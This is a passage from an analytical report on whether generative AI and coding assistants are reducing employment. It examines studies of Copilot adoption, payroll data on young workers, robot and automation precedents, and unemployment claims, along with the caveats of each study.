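Humlum and Vestergaard note that hiring and firing are about as cheap in Denmark as in the United States, so strict employment protection is unlikely to explain this result. A bigger limitation is that the data end in December 2024, about a year before the point when, according to the leaders of Cloudflare and Block, AI became good enough to change how many people they needed. The study shows that two years of chatbots did not lead to job losses at Danish workplaces that encouraged their use, but it is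 not evidence about agents that work for hours on their own.

### When adopters grow at their rivals' expense

Even if AI caused the growth in Ramp's data, total employment may not have risen. Herrera reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson responded to the study by noting that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters".

Suppose two firms compete for the same customers, and each has 100 employees. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 105 employees, while the other loses business and shrinks to 92. The adopter is now 14 percent larger than its rival, but the two firms together employ three fewer people than before. The 14 percent gap includes the rival's losses as well as the adopter's growth. This could also affect the Ramp study, which uses later adopters as its comparison group, because some of them may compete with the early adopters.

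*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015. Hours worked rose by 10.9 percent more at firms that bought robots than at similar firms that did not. This is very close to the result for Ramp's heavy adopters and, taken alone, would suggest that robots are good for employment.

They then measured how much each firm's competitors had adopted. For every 10 percentage points of rivals' adoption, weighted by sales, a firm's own employment fell by 2.5 percent. The robot buyers were large and accounted for about a fifth of manufacturing employment, so these losses outweighed the gains:

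+0.7% from growth at adopters − 3.9% from losses to adopting rivals = −3.2% of industry employment

Acemoglu and colleagues do not count jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries. The firms that bought robots may have been about to expand anyway, which would make the gain from robots smaller than it looks.

AI could turn out differently from robots because it is much more common and a good deal of its use goes into new products rather than cheaper versions of old ones. Only 1 percent of the French firms bought robots, so adopters had many rivals to take customers from. So far there is no sign of losses at rivals large enough to cancel the growth at AI adopters. Liu and Webber found no fall in job adverts in industries with more AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that the 11 occupations they studied kept a stable 20 percent share of all hours worked in Denmark. But the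 industry estimates are imprecise, and heavy adopters in the Ramp sample are so small that any job losses at their competitors would go unnoticed.

Unlike Ramp's study, Gupta, Qian and colleagues' *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026) found that US start-ups whose tasks were more exposed to generative AI reduced employment within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles. Investors then funded more new companies, which offset the losses and left total employment unchanged. But the people who lost those jobs were unemployed for longer than usual and moved to lower-paying work, even though other start-ups were hiring. The study measured exposure rather than use, and two quarters is very fast for a tool that few firms had yet built into their work.

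### Who loses out at a growing firm

Research on earlier automation in the Netherlands also suggests that a firm's growing headcount can hide harm to its staff. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that firms that automated grew faster than firms that did not, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated.

The same team then followed the employees in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020). Their data cover 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016 and include what each firm paid outside specialists for automation, such as warehouse systems, self-service checkouts and automated customer service. The 2020 draft defines an automation event as a year in which these payments made up at least three times their usual share of the firm's total costs. About 29 percent of the firms had at least one such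 year.

After an automation event, people who had been at the firm for three years or more became more likely to leave. In the final version of *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025), these workers lost an average of 9 percent of one year's earnings over the following five years, or €3,600 for someone earning €40,000 a year. The average includes everyone who stayed and lost nothing, so those who left and could not find work must have lost far more. The losses came from fewer days of work, not lower daily pay, and were larger for older workers and at smaller firms.

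A growing firm can still displace some of its staff, because the people it hires are often not the people whose work it automates. A retailer that installs self-service checkouts may open more shops and employ more people in logistics, but this doesn't help a 58-year-old cashier who can't do those jobs. Ramp's result for heavy adopters is strong evidence against the idea that firms generally shrink when they start paying for AI, but it doesn't rule out this kind of displacement.

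Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. Most of the AI that firms in the Ramp and Danish studies used was more like a computer, because an employee operated it and decided what to do with the result. An agent that answers customers or closes the accounts by itself is more like the automation the Dutch firms bought. If that comparison is right, the lack of visible job losses from chatbots is a poor guide to what happens at firms that hand whole tasks to agents.

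## A natural experiment with an AI coding assistant

The studies of AI spending, job adverts and Danish workplaces share a weakness because the firms chose whether and when to adopt AI. Raymond and Dillon studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about a company's existing code and suggests code as a programmer types. When firms adopted it depended partly on contracts they had signed years earlier.

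### How the same firms can seem to prove either side

Raymond and Dillon first showed that simple comparisons can be badly misleading. They compared firms that bought Copilot by June 2025 with firms that did not, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Relative to the other firms, adopters hired 10.1 percent fewer technical workers after that date, but their technical headcount was 6.7 percent higher. The same comparison could therefore be used to argue that AI eliminates jobs or that it creates them.

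Both would be wrong, because the adopters had hired unusually many people in the technology boom of 2021. Suppose a firm hires 250 people in 2021 and ends the year with 1,100 employees. It hires 200 in 2022 and 170 in 2023, while 150 leave each year. By the end of 2023, its yearly hiring has fallen 32 percent, but its headcount has risen 6 percent, to 1,170. A second firm hires 150 people and loses 150 every year, so its hiring and headcount stay the same. If only the first firm buys an AI tool, the tool will seem to have reduced hiring and raised employment, even if nobody uses it.

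The contradiction remains if one compares each firm before and after the month it bought Copilot. Hiring is 5.1 percent lower and technical headcount is 1.8 percent higher. Adopters were larger from the start, averaging 10,754 employees against 4,218 at the other firms. They had also grown by 10.5 percent in the year to September 2022, about twice as fast as the rest.

An earlier study of Copilot reached the opposite conclusion about hiring. Researchers at LinkedIn and GitHub, both owned by Microsoft, compared Copilot buyers with similar firms in a sample of about 26,000. As Amor reports in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, the buyers were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month. But Mar Carpanelli, one of the researchers, told Amor that early adopters "are not a random sample of firms" and that the increase partly reflects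 their other characteristics.

That study also measured whether a firm hired at least one engineer in a month, so it would miss a drop from ten hires a month to seven. Raymond and Dillon found no change in the chance of making any technical hire either, but the firms in their data hired fewer people.

### Contract reviews set before Copilot existed

In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researchers' control sort people or firms almost at random. Here the circumstance was the date of a corporate customer's contract review with GitHub. Engineers at a large company usually can't install a new tool until lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have approved it. The reviews already took place about once a year and brought these people together. Even before Copilot, the share of firms that bought more ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10 to 40 percent around a review.

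All 5,414 firms in the study were GitHub customers before the corporate version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon used the review dates in GitHub's records from December 2022. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had a convenient opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November, and neither firm had chosen its date with Copilot in mind.

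The reviews led firms to buy Copilot. After twelve months, a reviewed firm was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have it than a firm still waiting for its review. Firms do not seem to have bought it early because a review was coming. In each month before a review, about 4 percent of the firms without Copilot bought it, and that rate jumped only in the review month.

Firms with early and late reviews were similar in their earlier growth, hiring rates and industries, but those with early reviews were larger. This was because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest customers early in the calendar year, and later reviews stayed close to the original signing dates. The size difference could distort the results if large and small firms were following different trends. When Raymond and Dillon allowed for separate trends by size and industry, the effects on technical hiring and separations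 changed by less than one percentage point.

### From the effect of a review to the effect of adoption

Most firms did not adopt Copilot because of a review. Some already had it, and others still did not want it. The average difference between reviewed and unreviewed firms is therefore much smaller than the effect on a firm that adopted because of its review. Raymond and Dillon estimate that larger effect with a division:

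effect of adoption = effect of a review on hiring / effect of a review on adoption

Suppose reviews lead 20 of 100 similar firms to adopt the assistant, and average hiring across all 100 falls by 6 percent. If the other 80 did not change their hiring, hiring at the 20 adopters must have fallen by 30 percent.

Four quarters after a review, the logarithm of quarterly technical hiring was 0.073 lower, and the probability of having adopted Copilot was 21.5 points higher:

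−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340

A change of −0.340 in the logarithm is a fall of 29 percent, because e^−0.340 is 0.71. A firm that had been making 55 technical hires a quarter would make 39.

The division is valid only if reviews affected hiring solely by getting firms to adopt Copilot. Raymond and Dillon count a firm as an adopter from its first licence. A firm that already had a few licences may have used its review to buy thousands more, which would not count as adoption. If it then hired less, the division would attribute that fall to the new adopters, and the 29 percent figure would be too high. This is probably not a large problem, since firms generally licensed most of their technical staff once they adopted.

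### Fewer hires, mainly of junior programmers

In the monthly data, hiring began to fall about five months after a review and was 7.6 percent lower after twelve months. Open technical job adverts fell by 14 percent, although that estimate is less certain. Adverts stayed open about as long as before, so the drop seems to have happened because firms wanted fewer people, not because they had trouble finding them.

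The table shows the quarterly estimates four quarters after a review, converted from logarithms into percentages. The last column gives the 95 percent interval for firms that adopted because of their review.

| | All reviewed firms | Firms that adopted because of the review | 95% interval for these adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
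| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |
| Technical separations | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |

All the intervals include zero, though the one for junior software engineers only just does. They are wide because a review changed adoption at only about one firm in five, and dividing by that share multiplies the uncertainty about hiring by about five. The evidence that hiring fell is stronger than the evidence that it fell by 29 percent. The monthly fall of 7.6 percent across all reviewed firms is statistically significant, but the quarterly fall of 7 percent is not.

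In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon had reported a larger fall, 36 percent, with an interval from 3 to 65 percent. Most of the difference comes from the switch to quarterly data, since the monthly estimate in the November paper is still 34 percent. But if the choice between monthly and quarterly data decides whether the interval includes zero, the result is not very secure.

The shift away from junior programmers is more certain. Raymond and Dillon had a language model estimate, from job descriptions written by employees, how much of each role consisted of writing, testing and debugging code. Coding averaged 47 percent of the role for software engineers and 5 percent for design engineers. Neither coding nor seniority alone predicted the fall in hiring. Junior hiring fell in the four roles with the most coding but not in the four with the least, while experienced hiring showed no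 such pattern. The difference between the junior and experienced patterns is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical recruits started in the four roles with the most coding. The estimates imply that adoption reduces this share to 52 percent, probably because senior engineers now use Copilot for small coding tasks they used to give to junior staff. Senior engineers' own jobs also include designing systems and taking responsibility for them. In experiments, AI tends to speed up novices the most, but this did not lead firms that adopted Copilot to hire more of them.

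Firms also seem to have become more selective when hiring experienced software engineers. After reviews, recruits had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. The increase in experience is hard to believe, though. If it came only from firms that adopted the assistant because of their review, their recruits would have nearly seven more years of experience, when experienced engineers previously averaged 8.7. About half of the profiles lack a graduation year, so missing data or chance may have inflated the result.

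### Could the reviews have affected hiring in other ways?

A contract review might coincide with a firm's annual budgeting or with its purchase of AI tools for the whole office. Hiring could then drop after a review even if Copilot had no effect. Raymond and Dillon tested this by looking at accountants, who worked at 98 percent of the firms and whose work general AI tools can also help with. Accountant hiring was about 3.5 percent higher a year after a review, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The standard error in the July slides makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely, and a company-wide hiring freeze should have caused a fall that large.

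They also set each firm's review date a year earlier, before the corporate version of Copilot was on sale. If reviews normally led to less hiring, hiring should have fallen after those dates too. They found no significant effect, but the test is weak because it covers only two quarters after a review, while most of the fall after the real reviews came in the third and fourth. After two quarters, hiring was 3 percent lower in the test and 5 percent lower after the real reviews, and neither figure differs significantly from zero.

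The pattern within the technical workforce is more convincing. A budget cut in the IT department would probably reduce junior hiring in every technical role, including cybersecurity and infrastructure, not just in the roles where Copilot is most useful.

### How much of the hiring slump did Copilot cause?

Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 people per firm each quarter. The estimated effect of adoption is also 29 percent, but that does not mean Copilot caused the whole fall. Technical hiring started to decline in March 2022, ten months before the corporate version went on sale and around the time US interest rates began to rise. Firms that never bought Copilot also cut their hiring.

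Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot accounts for between 10 and 51 percent of the fall. They get the lowest figure by applying the average effect of a review to every firm, and the highest by assuming that every adopter responded as strongly as the firms that adopted because of a review. The highest figure may be too high, since firms that were eager to buy Copilot may have had more new software to build. Firms still waiting for a review may also have hired some of the candidates whom adopters did not, which would make the estimated effect too large. At least half of the fall therefore probably had other causes.

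### Did layoffs really not rise?

Raymond and Dillon conclude that layoffs were not an important way for these firms to adjust. Twelve months after a review, technical separations were 2.9 percent higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and the estimate rules out a rise above about 12 percent. However, these figures are averages across all reviewed firms, most of which did not adopt because of the review. To find the limit for the firms that did, one has to divide again. The upper limit of 12 percent is 0.109 in logarithms, so

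0.109 / 0.193 ≈ 0.57, which is a rise of roughly 75 percent

This is approximate because it ignores uncertainty in the effect on adoption. The interval in the table accounts for uncertainty in both numbers, and its upper end is even higher, at 89 percent.

A 75 percent rise in departures would be very large. Before Copilot, about 1.9 percent of all staff left the average firm each month. At that rate, 16 of its 823 technical workers would leave in a normal month, and a 75 percent rise would add 12 more. Over a year, the extra departures would equal 17 percent of the technical staff, close to the fifth of its workforce that Cloudflare dismissed. There is no sign of such a rise in the data, but the study can't rule it out.

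The central estimate for adopters is a 17 percent rise in separations, or about three more a month. This may be noise, because separations were already about 3 percent higher than expected in some of the months before a review.

Across all reviewed firms, technical headcount was 1.6 percent lower after a year. Slower hiring can explain the whole decline without layoffs, since a 7.6 percent fall in hiring means about 16 fewer recruits a year at the average firm, or 2 percent of its technical staff. But the headcount estimate is also imprecise, and when scaled to adopters in the same way, it is consistent with a fall of more than a fifth.

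The separations in the data also combine layoffs with resignations. If engineers liked working with Copilot and fewer of them resigned, a firm could dismiss more people while total separations stayed the same. And because Raymond and Dillon weight every firm equally, large layoffs at a few of the biggest employers would hardly affect the average.

The study also covers only technical workers, who make up 12.6 percent of staff at these firms. It has no results on separations among the middle managers, finance staff and support agents who lost their jobs or moved in the Cloudflare and Salesforce cases. Even a precise finding of no extra layoffs among technical workers would not show that AI was harmless to the rest of the workforce.

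Dillon works at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and Raymond has had a Microsoft fellowship. The finding that its customers don't dismiss anyone is convenient for Microsoft, but the fall in junior hiring is less so. Other researchers can't easily check the results because the contract and licence records are private.

### What happened after June 2025

Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, just before agents that write and test code by themselves became common in large companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows 718 firms until March 2026, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams.

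After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests, which are batches of code sent to colleagues for review. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise detectably, and an increase of more than 12 percent is unlikely. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed changes. If people have to check everything an agent writes, a firm can't cut its staff in proportion to the increase in coding speed.

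Review may hold back output less at some firms. Savelieva's *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. It estimates that those who adopted agents merged 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Merged code has passed through the usual process and become part of the company's software. Savelieva cautions that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. If Microsoft wanted that much more software, it would not need fewer engineers.

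Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent. These limits are useful because they come from the period when the leaders of Cloudflare and Block said AI had changed how many people they needed. But Chen and Stratton compare firms by when they chose to adopt, so the selection problem applies here too, and growth at early adopters could hide job losses.

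### Which explanation fits?

The fall in junior programming jobs fits the substitution explanation best, because hiring fell where Copilot could do most of the work. This doesn't prove that Copilot had already replaced that labour, since managers may have stopped hiring because they expected it to. Nor does the result contradict the growth at heavy adopters in the Ramp data. Those firms averaged 27 employees, compared with about 8,300 in this study, and a small software company may respond to cheaper coding by building much more.

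Firms prefer to shrink by attrition rather than lay people off, which can explain why substitution would reduce hiring before it causes layoffs. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology also makes this argument, and the study's departure rate of 1.9 percent a month supports it. At that rate, a firm that hired nobody would lose about a fifth of its staff in a year.

The spending explanation fits poorly. Hiring 16 fewer people a quarter, or 64 a year, would save about $8 million in yearly pay at the average salary in Ramp's high-spending group. Spread over 823 technical workers, that is nearly $10,000 each, while a Copilot licence cost a few hundred dollars a year. Even if the people not hired were juniors on half that salary, the firms would have saved far more than the tool cost. A firm short of money would probably also have cut accountants and expensive senior engineers.

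The evidence partly supports the reorganisation explanation. Firms changed the mix of people they hired, with fewer juniors in coding roles and possibly better-qualified senior engineers. But they do not seem to have replaced their existing engineers with outsiders. Outside hiring of experienced software engineers fell by 13 percent after reviews, while the number of such posts that firms filled internally did not change significantly. If firms were dismissing engineers to bring in people with other skills, outside hiring should have fallen less.

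## Fewer hires or more dismissals in payroll and occupation data

Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot mainly reduced the hiring of junior programmers, but they studied only technical staff. If AI is replacing labour in the same way in other occupations, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI should be falling without widespread dismissals.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in the records of ADP, a company that handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups.

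Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

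Older workers in the same occupations did much better, with employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups growing by about 10 percent. Weak demand for what an occupation produces would normally hurt its older workers too, so any explanation for the gap has to apply mainly to the young.

The best-known estimate from this research is a 16 percent decline, reported in the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. It adjusted for other changes at each firm, and estimates of this kind have become less secure. In August 2025 the method gave a decline of about 11 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to exposure scores, the same method gave a decline of about 5 percent on data to June 2026, which could be due to chance. The next most exposed fifth still shows a decline of about 12 percent.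 The researchers now emphasise a simpler estimate, which shows a decline of 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

ADP's payroll sample also shows a larger gap than national surveys do. From 2022 to 2024, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points.

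### Hires and departures

Payroll records show when each person joins and leaves a firm. Since 2022, young workers' separation rates have fallen at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones, while a gap has opened in hiring. This is good evidence against mass dismissals of young staff, though fewer resignations could still have offset some extra layoffs.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found in official US employer records that the most exposed industries hired fewer 22- to 24-year-olds as soon as ChatGPT came out. Employment in that age group in these industries fell by about 12 percent over ten quarters, mainly because of the drop in hiring.

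However, Meng and Chen (2026) use the same official records in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* to show that the split between hires and departures depends on how one counts short jobs. If a company hires someone in January who leaves in February, one method counts a hire and a separation. Another leaves the job out because it counts only hires who are still there at the end of the quarter and departures of people who were there at its start.

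The table shows how much hires and separations contributed to the decline in young workers in exposed industries from 2023 to 2025, relative to older workers and to other industries. The units are log points, which are close to percentage points.

| Treatment of jobs that start and end within a quarter | Hires | Separations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | −4.6 | −19.1 | −23.7 |
| Left out | −14.8 | −8.9 | −23.7 |

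Hires account for a fifth of the total in the first row and more than three-fifths in the second, so the claim that the adjustment came through hiring holds for jobs that last but not for all jobs. Ageing and differences in definitions bring the actual fall in relative employment down to 17.8 points.

Relative to other industries, the hiring rate in exposed industries fell proportionally slightly less for young people than for older workers, so these records don't show that employers turned against young applicants in particular either. But young people change jobs more often, so a general hiring slowdown reduces their employment more. If a firm normally hires the equivalent of 60 percent of its young staff and 20 percent of its older staff each year, and cuts both rates by a quarter while departures stay the same, its young workforce shrinks by 15 percent and its older workforce by 5 percent.

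None of these data show which firms used AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used US CVs and job adverts to study firms that adopted it. According to Meng and Chen, the study found that these firms slowed their hiring of junior staff. This links the decline to AI use more directly than exposure scores can, though the selection problem remains. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that adopted AI.

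### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

The decline began too early for AI to explain all of it. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that almost half of the fall in the payroll data had happened by June 2023, when few companies were making serious use of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the two are economists at Google and date the turning point to several months before ChatGPT's release. They mainly blame the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and a firm that stops expanding needs fewer recruits. Google sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion, but their objection about timing is strong.

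Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, but the remaining 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal.

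In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was still 18 points after allowing for this sensitivity. But the sensitivity scores come from the years before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies.

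They conceded more on timing. When they controlled for changes at each firm, the decline became clear only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. This makes AI a more plausible cause of the later decline, since by then AI was more capable and more firms were using it. But it also means that the 19 percent figure, which is measured from November 2022, can't all be due to AI. The 2024 date also comes from the same kind of estimate that the August revision made less secure.

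The decline also appears late in the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey. Meng and Chen find a gap for young workers of only about 2 percent from November 2022 to June 2025, but 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. This is not firm evidence either, because the 12 percent gap shrinks to 2 percent, which could be due to chance, when every combination of state and occupation counts equally.

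The last interest rate increase was in July 2023, so rates can't easily explain why the payroll gap kept widening after July 2025. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline in young workers' employment to monetary policy, but finds no evidence that it explains the sudden drop in hires.

A more serious problem for the AI explanation is that young workers in exposed industries fell behind by similar amounts in earlier downturns. Meng and Chen applied the same exposure scores to the periods around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions, long before generative AI, and found gaps of about 15 and 18 percent, compared with 16 percent recently. One reason may be that young people depend on new vacancies. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) argues this about the current "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. However, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier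 periods but not in the recent one.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved, from 18 to 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The most specific evidence for AI as a cause is that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's model Claude to carry out tasks rather than to help with them. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this automating use. There was no such pattern for use that helps workers with their tasks. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom would not obviously produce this difference. AI has therefore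 probably reduced the hiring of young people since about 2024, but by less than 19 percent.

### Why firms stop hiring before they dismiss people

An unfilled vacancy saves the whole wage at once, while a dismissal has costs. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, reduces the decision to a simple rule. A firm replaces an employee with AI if

(w − c) × 12 > F

where w is the wage per period, c is the cost of AI per period, and F is the cost of firing someone. The firm looks 12 periods ahead.

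Fofanah treats F as a single number, but in practice it combines severance, lost knowledge, damage to morale and the risk of having to recruit again if the AI works less well than expected. A firm that has only left a post empty can quickly advertise it again.

If an employee costs $5,000 a month, AI can do the same work for $4,000, and firing her costs $30,000, switching to AI saves $12,000 in a year, which is less than the firing cost. The firm therefore keeps her but doesn't hire a replacement if she resigns. If the price of the AI drops to $2,000 a month, the yearly saving rises to $36,000 and firing her pays. Cheaper AI can therefore turn a hiring freeze into layoffs. The same can happen if the firm becomes more confident in the software, which lowers the firing cost, or if resignations fall and attrition becomes too slow.

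Fofanah's October 2026 simulation uses this rule in a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, where AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Its parameters are invented, and Fofanah warns that the results are not estimates for real markets. The table shows the main results. The last row assumes that customers respond less to lower prices.

| Cost of AI compared with the wage | Fewer people employed | Through layoffs | Through less hiring |
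|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 27.7 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 70%, less responsive demand | 21.6 | 8.6 | 13.0 |

When AI is cheap, layoffs account for more job losses than reduced hiring does, but only if demand responds enough for firms to grow. If demand responds less, firms create fewer openings and reduced hiring again accounts for more of the losses. Cheap AI also eliminates fewer jobs in total than expensive AI, because it lets firms expand and some of the new positions go to people.

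The second row is the least realistic. AI at full wage cost displaces so many people because the AI systems in the model apply for openings in every period, whereas a real company has little reason to install software that costs as much as an employee. The more useful result is that the balance between layoffs and hiring can shift as AI prices fall. Data from years when AI was weak or expensive to deploy may therefore not show how firms will adjust later.

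### How much can "no effect" hide?

Several studies have found no clear fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) ask how large a fall these studies could have missed.

From late 2024 to mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if firms had turned every saved hour into a job cut, total employment would be only about 2 percent lower. An effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment.

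Meng and Chen call this extreme case full conversion and use it as a benchmark. Workers saved about 36 hours for every 100 hours they spent using AI, so full conversion would reduce employment by roughly 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of working time spent using AI.

They then redid a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations grew by about 1 percent relative to the others, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 8 percent. Full conversion would have reduced relative employment in these occupations by about 4.6 percent, which the data can't exclude. The lower end of the interval corresponds to a response of 0.39, above the full-conversion benchmark of 0.36. A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, can't exclude full conversion either, because its upper limit is 0.45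 and the benchmark is 0.35.

So "no effect found" here means that AI had not reduced employment in exposed occupations by much more than 5 percent relative to others. That rules out a collapse, but not the possibility that firms used all the time AI saved to employ fewer people. The result is close, though, and one version of the Yale comparison excluded that possibility until Meng and Chen ran more simulations. The calculation also assumes that all occupations respond to AI time in the same way and that AI time rises in proportion to exposure.

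Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish data are more informative. Meng and Chen use them, with further assumptions, to calculate that job losses among young workers could have equalled at most about a third of the working time saved by AI.

### Layoffs and unemployment in exposed jobs

Unemployment has not risen faster among exposed workers. SIEPR finds that since 2022 it has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Meng and Chen compare young workers in exposed occupations with prime-age workers and other occupations, and find a difference of 0.1 points for July 2025 to September 2026, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. However, unemployment figures by occupation would miss graduates who never found a first job in exposed work and may have stayed in education or taken less exposed work.

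Claims for unemployment insurance are closer to a count of layoffs, since people who resign usually don't qualify. According to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, new claims nationally were still historically low, at 199,000, in the week to August 1, 2026, while the hiring rate for June was only 3.4 percent.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) groups claims by the AI exposure of the occupation each person selects when filing. It finds no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations through May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–2019, but the increase is not statistically significant.

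TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge* describes a test of the claims data on six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" layoffs. About 58 percent of the affected employees filed a claim within ten weeks. The data would therefore probably show a large wave of such layoffs, but would miss people who quickly found other work.

Hyman and colleagues found that unemployment claims did rise after ChatGPT's release among college graduates in highly exposed occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in the information and professional services industries. Many of these claims were still above their pre-pandemic level in May 2026. Technology companies were undoing their pandemic hiring for part of this time, but that explains the claims less convincingly in 2025 and 2026. The rise in claims is the clearest sign in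 the wider data that exposed workers are losing jobs as well as failing to get them. However, it fits all three explanations, because the claims don't show why the employer cut the job.
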